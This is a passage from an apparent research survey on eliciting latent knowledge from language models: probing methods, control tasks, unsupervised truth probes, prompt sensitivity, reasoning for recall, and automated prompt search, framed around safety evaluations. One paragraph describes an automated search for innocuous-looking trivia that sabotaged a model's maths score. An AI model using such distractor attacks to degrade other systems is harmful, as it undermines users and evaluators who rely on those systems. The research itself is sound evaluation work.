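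The study compared three external methods with one probe. The first method scores an answer by the probability that the model writes it when asked the question, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability that the model responds "correct". The probe reads the model's activations after it has processed both the question and a proposed answer.

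Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. The models gave one "greedy" answer to each question, taking the most likely next word at every step, and 1,000 randomly sampled answers. Another language model graded the answers. On 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

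They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, they gave the probe the correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. A probe trained instead on right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones could learn to detect whether the model knows the subject, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

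The probe gave a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external method, and Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) did well there. With only the other two external scores, Llama's gap would have been much larger. The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but the researchers tried only three, so a better external method could shrink the gap, just as a better probe could widen it.

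### The Volvo B58

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma, the candidates were two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
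| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8.

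K measures only the order in which the probe ranks the answers. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so it would have rejected every answer on the list at an ordinary cutoff of 0.5. The example is also easier than it looks, because both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do. Ranking answers by shared words would also have scored 8/8. That shortcut would rarely help with a question about someone's spouse, but a K of 1 on a single question is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

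### Answers the model never wrote

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also report 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes a question only if no sample was correct in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. This count excludes the Volvo question because Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo".

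The probability condition can't exclude many questions, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 times. Most of the difference between 9% and 7.2% therefore probably comes from questions like the Volvo one, where the model wrote a correct answer in different words. The 7.2%, or about 125 questions per model, is the better figure for facts that the model almost never produces. It may still be too high, because the probe only had to rank correct answers above the wrong answers in the sample, and adding more wrong answers could only reduce the number of perfect rankings.

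The researchers also measured how often each way of choosing an answer gave a correct one:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's first choice | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's first choice, with the correct answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
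| Oracle | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The oracle picks a correct answer whenever the sample contains one, so its score is the share of questions that the model got right at least once (its pass@1,000). Some of those successes will have been lucky guesses. The probe picked a correct answer on 23.7% of questions. On about another 21%, the sample contained a correct answer but the probe ranked a wrong one higher. Adding the reference answer to samples that lacked it raised the probe's score by 8.3 points, but that version can't be used on new questions because it requires already having the answer.

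Gemma had the largest gap in K, but its probe beat the most probable sampled answer by only half a point. K depends on how every pair is ranked, while choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first. A probe can therefore raise K a lot by ranking the lower candidates better, without choosing any more correct answers.

### Requests a model can sort but not label

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found a bigger difference between probes and answers. They sorted requests to an AI assistant by three yes-or-no features: whether the assistant must look something up, whether it must process the information, and whether it must change something in the outside world. Booking a flight changes something, for example, while checking the price doesn't. They trained a probe for each feature on 1,600 labelled requests, using activations from just before the model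 began to answer. They also gave the model the definitions and four examples and asked it to label the requests itself.

On 920 new requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three features right 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the model's stated labels. Across four models, the probes scored 92.5–94.8% and the stated labels 54–69%.

Most of this gap is probably not hidden knowledge. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests alone, and these scored 83–86%. The best one beat Llama's stated labels by about 18 points without using Llama, compared with 26 points for Llama's probes. The labels also follow conventions that a model would not know in advance. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plainly means to book one. The probes could learn such conventions from 1,600 examples, while the model had a written rule and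 four examples. The researchers caution that the result doesn't rule out that the models could state the labels under other prompts or training.

The probes seem to detect more than the wording of a request. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions "Current Stock" but already contains the number the user wants, the text classifiers fell to 36–39% and the probes to 58–62%.

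### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also tested the probes on their control task, in which every word gets a random label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

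The same check can expose a false finding. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a neural-network probe had an object's colour among its ten best guesses 82–88% of the time, but it scored 88–99% on the control task, so its high score on colour doesn't show that the model's activations encode colour.

Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why memorization should count against a probe and argues for more complex probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probes read activations from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends partly on the probe's capacity to memorize and partly on the activations, for example on how easily a probe can identify the word from them.

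Usable information is a more general way to think about this choice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In classical information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For anyone else they contain almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

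I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the average loss, in bits, of the best predictor in V that doesn't see X, and H_V(Y | X) is the average loss of the best one that does. Suppose Y is a label that is equally often true and false. Without the activations, the best predictor gives each value a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the loss falls to about 0.15 bits, so the activations contain about 0.85 bits of information about the label that a linear probe can use.

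Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as deciphering a message does, and this also happens inside language models. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from premises. A probe of its activations had an AUC of at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 by layer 16, although the model computes the later layers entirely from the earlier ones. A powerful enough probe could have worked out the logic from the first layer, but its score would have reflected the probe's ability rather than the model's. A probe score therefore depends on which probes the researcher allowed, just as an elicited score depends on which procedures the evaluator allowed.

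### How much of the gap needs a probe

Villuri and colleagues' small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid. The correct answer was "no" for half of them, so the model scored 50%. A probe of its activations scored 89.8%, but most of the information behind that gap of nearly 40 points was also present in the model's output. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. That margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the cutoff for a "yes" answer raised accuracy to 81.0% without using the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.980 for the output and 0.989 for the probe.

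*FactoryBench* (2026) describes a similar bias in a model that read data from industrial machines. A probe detected faults with 83% accuracy, while the model tended to answer that there was a fault.

A misplaced cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question and moving a cutoff doesn't change their order. The probe also beat P(True), which is close to the output score that Villuri and colleagues used. A more concerning result from their study is that when models wrote out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier given only the text. The correct answers in the probe's training data all matched the dataset's wording, and the wrong ones were sampled with high randomness, so the probe may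 have learned something about how correct answers look. Short names offer fewer such cues than whole sentences do, but comparing the probe with a text-only classifier would still be worthwhile.

A probe can also succeed because it detects which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, from either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. Overall, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from the other's activations. On questions where only one model was right, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This suggests that activations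 carry some information about a model's own memory for facts, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests.

### What a probe can miss

A linear probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two numbers in the activation have the same sign and "no" when they have opposite signs. The two numbers determine the answer, but no weighted sum gets all four combinations of signs right. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a linear probe can fail even on linearly stored information if the model stores many features in the same numbers.

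*Steerable but Not Decodable* tested whether a task's answers could be read from a model's activations in 72 combinations of model and task. Applying the model's own output layer to the intermediate activations was enough in 61 of them. One more needed a trained version of that method, and five needed a neural-network probe. None of these methods worked in the remaining five, although adding a vector to the activations could still steer the model's behaviour on the task.

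Most probes read one layer at one point in the text, so they can miss knowledge that a model uses in stages. In Choo and colleagues' study, the best layers for the three features were 14, 7 and 16, so a single-layer probe might have missed part of the pattern. The steps of a long calculation may never all appear in the same activation.

A probe can't read an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid to a model and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. A probe of the model's activations before it answered had an AUC of 0.70 with two or three moves but only 0.58 with four to six, where they concluded that there was no hidden answer to find. That conclusion doesn't cover what the model could work out by reasoning. On the logic questions, letting the same model reason in writing before answering raised its accuracy from 50%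 to 90.2%.

Researchers have begun to probe models while they reason. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this for mathematics, where earlier work had found success harder to predict from the question alone. These probes need a further control. Activations late in a chain of reasoning may be associated with success more often than early ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by training a second probe with the success labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

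### Probes trained without labels

All these probes need correct labels, which nobody has for questions beyond human knowledge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then looks for a probe that gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

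(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which penalizes answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS scored 71.2%. The models' own answers scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the cutoff so that both answers were equally common. This adjustment to the output therefore achieved about half of CCS's apparent gain over the raw answers. A probe trained with correct labels on the same activations scored 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information they contained. When misleading prompts included wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while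 CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models were not misled, so this result comes from a single model.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than knowledge can minimize the CCS loss. Any yes-or-no feature of a question can do this, such as whether it contains the letter z. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

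The proof doesn't show that a linear probe would find such a feature in real activations, so the researchers tested this. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Label-free methods that had identified positive reviews well now did no better than chance, and many of the resulting probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The activations still distinguished positive from negative reviews, though less prominently, so the probes' failure wasn't evidence that the model had lost this information.

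More recent methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods and probes trained on easy labelled examples. None was reliable when the data had a feature more prominent than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when some questions had no definite answer. On a set of political claims, most methods picked out the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the claim was accurate.

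Correct labels solve this problem only where people can supply them. Where they can't, a probe may have learned what people believe rather than what is true, which is the same ambiguity as in Friedl and colleagues' code-checking example.

### Does ranking an answer count as knowing it?

Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and to the difference between understanding a word and being able to produce it. The comparison fits the experiment because the probe only judges answers given to the model. On about 56% of questions, every answer sampled from the model was wrong, so the researchers supplied the only correct answer.

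There is a good case for calling this knowledge. The wrong candidates were the model's own guesses, so they were hard to reject, and a probe choosing at random from a long list would rarely put the right answer first. The researchers also removed overlapping facts from the probe's training data, so the probe can't have learned the answers there. Unless the probe ranked the candidates by their wording, the ranking must come from the language model.

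But recognizing an answer requires less information than recalling it. Someone who has forgotten an author's publisher may still pick it from a list of five, perhaps by eliminating the other four. On the questions in *Inside-Out*, the three models knew 21.2% of the answers if knowing means giving the right answer under greedy decoding, and 32.0% if it means that a probe ranks the right answer first when that answer is supplied. Neither figure is an upper limit. Gekhman and colleagues needed only one internal scoring method to show that hidden knowledge exists, and they didn't look for the best one.

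A further experiment could narrow the gap between recognition and recall by having the probe score every record label in a directory of all known labels. If the correct label scored highest, the probe would have identified it using only the model's activations and a general list. For spouses, the list would have billions of names, and a probe that ranks the correct name above a few hundred wrong ones could easily fail to rank it above all the others.

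## Prompting, context and reasoning before the answer

Probing requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, but they can still change the prompt. A model computes its answer from its weights and the text in its context, so testing it with a single prompt shows only what it can do with that prompt.

### How much a score depends on the prompt

Researchers have known for years that the wording of a prompt matters. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues tested language models as stores of facts by having them complete sentences, and others then looked for sentences that drew out more facts. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from this later work in which "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y" for finding out what office someone held. But "elected" also favours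 "president" and rules out "professor", so part of the gain may have come from a hint. Reporting the best of many prompts also risks picking one that suits the test by luck.

Many public leaderboards still give every model the same fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual prompts of one such leaderboard, HELM, with four alternatives, using six models from 2024 and 2025 and seven benchmarks. Using each model's best prompt raised average scores by about 6 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models on five benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21.0% to 35.3%, while o3 Mini, which reasons before answering anyway, went only from 34.0% to 34.7%. o3 Mini's 13-point lead on the leaderboard disappeared once the prompt told Claude to reason.

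Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced most of the improvement, raising the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two automated methods that also searched for good examples or instructions reached 66.3%, but one of them lowered scores substantially in some cases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with that method, compared with 68.5% when simply asked to reason.

Irrelevant text can lower scores far more. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for harmless-looking sentences that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut the score from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the final answer was a literal copy of the placeholder from the formatting instruction, so the 10% is weak evidence of how much mathematics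 the model could do.

### Stored facts that a bare question misses

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate the facts a model has stored from those it can recall when asked. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions for each of their 2,150 facts. One fact comes from the Wikipedia page for Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again.

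Two of the ten questions give the model the page's text up to just before Paterson's name. One has the model continue the text, and the other asks who the bassist was. Four more give no text from the page. Two of them ask for the bassist, in different words, and two reverse the fact and ask which band Paterson formed. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of those four.

Each model answered every question eight times. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It has *encoded* a fact if, without reasoning first, it passes either question with the page's text. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four open questions. Testing knowledge both with and without reasoning gives five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile.

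| Profile | With the page's text | Without it | Without it, after reasoning | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Pass | Pass | Either | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Pass | Fail | Pass | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Pass | Fail | Fail | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Fail | Fail | Fail | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
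| Inference without encoding | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The Love and Money fact could fall in any row, depending on the model. If a model names Paterson after reading the start of the page, but can't say which band he formed when asked without the page, it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it. If it can then reach Love and Money by reasoning about what the members of Friends Again did next, the fact counts as recall with reasoning. If reasoning doesn't help, it counts as a recall failure. A model that answers all four open questions correctly without reasoning first has direct recall. A model that can't name Paterson even after reading the start of the page has an encoding failure, unless it can work out the answers from other things it knows, which would be inference without encoding.

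Reasoning recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but didn't know directly, and 58% of such facts for Gemini 3 Pro. The range across the models trained to reason was 40–65%.

Larger models store more facts, but they don't always get better at using them. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

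Rarity reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts much more than its storage of them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. A test that doesn't let a model reason before answering will therefore underestimate its knowledge most on obscure material.

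Reasoning also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Rewording a question, however, made no detectable difference. None of the 104 statistical tests comparing questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions was significant. This doesn't contradict the earlier work on prompts. Both versions were clear questions, and the grader accepted answers in any wording, which left little room to misunderstand the task or the format. The tests also compared overall success rates, so one wording could have done better on some facts and worse on others without affecting the result.

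### Whether the passage shows that a fact was stored

The conclusion that strong models have stored nearly everything depends on the questions that include the page's text, which may let a model guess the answer. Before naming the bassist, the model reads that Love and Money formed in Glasgow in 1985, along with the other three founders' names. A model that never stored the sentence about Paterson might still name him if it associated him with those musicians.

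To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues selected facts that the preceding text doesn't give away, and they turned reasoning off. But a model can make a simple association without written reasoning. The smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so they aren't easy to guess from the passages with little background knowledge. Larger models know more, and some of their higher encoding rate may come from better guessing. A useful control would be to ask the same kinds of questions about events after a model's training ended, where any success would have to be a guess. The estimate can also be too low, since a model may have stored a fact and still fail both questions.

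The reversed questions also account for much of the recall gap, because neither encoding question reverses the fact. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, GPT-5's recall gap would shrink from about 35% of its encoded facts to about 17%.

The choice of facts also affects the result. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training. The researchers also discarded any fact with an ambiguous question, which removed more than half of the 5,000 candidates. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other sources. A model that has stored 98% of a set of clear facts from Wikipedia may have stored far less of the facts in specialist journals.

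Calderon and colleagues suggest that their results may explain the hidden knowledge found in studies such as *Inside-Out*, where probes picked out correct answers that a model almost never wrote. In their view, such knowledge may only appear to be confined to the activations, and the right context could bring it out in the model's answers. This is plausible, but the two studies used different models and different facts, so neither tests it. The context that worked in Calderon and colleagues' study was also the page that states the fact. An evaluator checking whether a model has some dangerous piece of knowledge may have no such page, or may not know which one to use.

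### Reasoning as a way to remember

It is clear why reasoning helps with a long calculation, but less clear why it should help a model recall a fact, such as who played bass in a band. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find the stored fact itself, much as people remember a name by thinking about related things.

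For models trained to reason, reasoning increased the number of questions they answered correctly on nearly every try. Luck doesn't explain this, because more varied answers alone would not make a model more consistent. Three of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, got more questions right at least once in eight tries, but fewer right consistently. An evaluator who prompts such a model to think step by step may therefore be getting a wider range of guesses.

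Inference is harder to distinguish from recall. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they didn't know directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. That fits recall, but inference could also produce this pattern, because a model that lacks one fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it. The researchers favour recall because each question is about a single fact and needs no chain of deductions. The distinction matters less for estimating what the weights hold, since everything that reasoning adds, apart from lucky guesses, comes from the model itself.

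Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out answers to single-fact questions that are otherwise effectively unreachable. They attribute this to the extra computation the model gets by writing more text before it answers, and to the related facts it writes down, which make the right answer easier to reach. If the model invents one of those facts, however, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Choosing lines of reasoning whose factual statements were all true improved accuracy.

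A score with reasoning turned on isn't an upper limit either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models don't need this instruction for mathematics or programming, but the comparison showed that they don't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default. Reinforcement learning could teach them to make better use of the knowledge they had stored. Developers mostly train models to reason on problems with logical solutions, and the reasoning that helps a model remember something may be quite different.

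### Asking with examples instead of instructions

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of wording by leaving out instructions altogether. To test whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they give it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and see what comes next. In general, the prompt is

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

where each x is a subject, each y is the matching answer, and the last x is the subject in question. The model has to infer from the list what the question is. The researchers used 50 examples, because the scores had largely levelled off by then.

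The examples in a prompt have to be true, but the model doesn't have to know them. When researchers replaced 40 of 200 Nobel laureates with invented people, Mistral-7B predicted the other laureates' birth years about as well as before. When they instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong birth years, its predictions for the others became much worse.

Across 12 types of fact and four open models, the method got 61% of the answers right on average, compared with 45% for human-written prompts and 32% for prompts mined automatically from text. Much of the advantage came from showing the model what an answer should look like. When the researchers removed the problem of format by comparing the probabilities of 100 possible answers, the method scored 78% and the human-written prompts 71%.

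The comparison also favored the list, because the researchers picked three human-written prompts at random for each type of fact instead of using the best ones, and included no examples with them. For one type of fact, they put the prompts' wording back between the subjects and answers in the list and kept the number of examples the same. The plain list did about as well as this version, or slightly better for some models. The gain therefore seems to come from having many examples, and leaving out the instructions did little except remove a source of hints.

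With this method, Wu and colleagues compared 49 open models on 20,000 facts. In almost every case, a model fine-tuned for chat scored lower than its base model, and the base models also got right most of the facts that the chat models did. Wu and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning reduces how much knowledge can be extracted. The experiment can't show whether the knowledge is gone, because the prompt may suit base models better. A bare list of names and dates looks much more like the documents they were trained to continue than like a conversation. But Ye and colleagues recovered some lost accuracy by restoring a fine-tuned model's original weights, so fine-tuning may also damage the knowledge itself. In either case, a safety evaluator who tests only the chat version may underestimate what its base model can recall.

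Wu and colleagues also point out that their method measures only one kind of knowledge. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", the answer shows that it connects Germany with Berlin in the way it connects France with Paris, but doesn't show that it would recognize this relation under the name "capital". A direct question tests the name instead of the parallel with France, and a model that passes one test may fail the other.

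### Automated prompt search and reinforcement learning

An evaluator can have software search for prompts instead of writing them by hand. In GEPA, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, a model attempts a few tasks with the current prompt. A language model then reads the attempts, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, the software tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. The software chooses the next prompt to improve from those in the pool that did best on at least one task, because the search tended to get stuck when it always chose the best prompt overall.

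The researchers compared this search, GEPA, with reinforcement learning, starting both from Qwen3 8B and the same simple prompts. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Task | Before | Reinforcement learning | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
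| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private details) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |

An evaluator who treated the reinforcement learning result as a ceiling would have put HotpotQA at 43%, although the untrained weights could reach 62% with a different prompt. Reinforcement learning's small gain from 24,000 attempts suggests that this training run was not very effective. It scored higher on AIME-2025, but by an average of about two problems out of 30, so neither method reliably finds what the other finds.

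The large gains also show that the benefit of automated search depends on the task. Aali and colleagues found that it added almost nothing once a prompt asked for reasoning, but most of their benchmarks consist of exam questions, where the task is already clear. In HotpotQA the model has to write search queries for a larger system, and the original prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's prompt specified that the query should look for documents the first search had missed, and included examples. The model could probably already write such a query once the prompt made its purpose clear.

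A prompt found by search can also give a model knowledge it lacked. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a recently introduced AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of corrections, its programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector calculations. A single prompt from GEPA raised this to 26.85%. During the search, however, the feedback could include passages from technical manuals, chosen to match the errors. The final prompt may therefore contain facts about the chip that GPT-4o had never seen, which would make it like the French dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out. Nobody set out to include such facts in the prompt, so an evaluator has to read it to check for them.

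The searches are also unreliable. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA three times on HotpotQA, each time with the same budget of 16,700 model calls. The resulting prompts scored 56.7%, 41.3% and 40.2%. An evaluator who ran the search once could easily have ended up 15 points below its best result. The choice of training examples also matters. According to *p1* (2026), a search's success depends on how the rewards vary, and keeping only the most informative examples improves searches based on reinforcement learning.

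### Estimating the value of text that nobody has tried

Spangher and colleagues studied which concepts one language model can convey to another in words, using 1,270 labelling tasks such as deciding whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labels some texts according to a prompt, and a second model tries to reconstruct the prompt from the labels. The first model then applies the reconstructed prompt to other texts, and the researchers measure how closely the resulting labels match those from the original prompt.

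They repeated this with 14 models of different sizes. For 65 of the concepts, many tied to identity and social groups, the fitted curve levelled off below what the best models achieved on simple rules that a computer can check. This is a limit on what the models can communicate to each other, not necessarily on what either one knows. The first model may recognize a community's in-jokes well while the second fails to work out the rule from the first model's labels.

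Prompting might also fail to convey a concept because nobody has found a good prompt for it. The researchers therefore estimated how much better the best prompt could be than the best one they had found. They couldn't include all possible prompts, because a prompt could contain the answers and score 100%. Their bound covers only prompts built from pieces of text that their chosen sources would eventually produce. These sources are a web search for advice, suggestions from a language model, and changes that GEPA made to its prompts.

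The estimate has two steps. The first borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the sources keep producing the same pieces, few new ones are left to find. If most pieces have turned up only once, there are probably many more. The estimated total is

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where S is the number of different pieces found so far, f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. With 81 pieces, of which 19 turned up once and 8 turned up twice, the formula gives 81 + (19 × 18)/(2 × 9) = 100, so about 19 pieces are missing.

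The second step is to estimate how much the missing pieces would raise the score. The researchers add pieces to a prompt one at a time, record the score, and fit a curve that levels off. If the fitted score with k pieces were 70 − 36/√k, it would be 66.0% with 81 pieces and 66.4% with 100. The 19 missing pieces would add only 0.4 points, and the fitted score would stay below 70% with any number of pieces.

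Spangher and colleagues list the assumptions behind the estimate and test several of them. The estimate assumes that the sources cover the text that matters, but for one benchmark the estimated total was 337 pieces when Qwen3-8B proposed them and 1,061 when a stronger model did. It also assumes that the draws are independent, but leaving out one batch at a time changed the total of 337 to between 159 and 498. The formula itself tends to underestimate the total. Another assumption is that hard-to-find pieces aren't unusually valuable, but on four of five benchmarks, pieces found only once were worth more than those found at least three times. The method also ignores anything that can't be split into pieces, such as the tone of a prompt. Most of these problems would make the estimated ceiling too low.

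The last assumption is that the score levels off. To test it, the researchers fitted the curve to the early part of each search and checked whether later prompts exceeded the predicted ceiling. Later prompts should exceed a 95% confidence ceiling 5% of the time, but they exceeded this one 27% of the time, and more than half the time on two of the six benchmarks. The researchers then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score in the search, and fitted the curve to a slightly longer early part. After these changes, prompts up to eight pieces ahead exceeded the ceiling only 2.4% of the time. But on five of the six benchmarks, the corrected ceiling for the whole search equaled the best score already found, so the estimate allowed for no improvement from untried text.

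## Repeated sampling, and reinforcement learning as a check on it

Unlike a prompt search, repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed and draws many answers to it, so it can reveal knowledge that appears in only one answer in a hundred. Researchers summarize the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Since 2025, some have treated pass@k at a large k as the limit of what a model can do, mainly because reinforcement learning (RL) seemed unable to exceed it.

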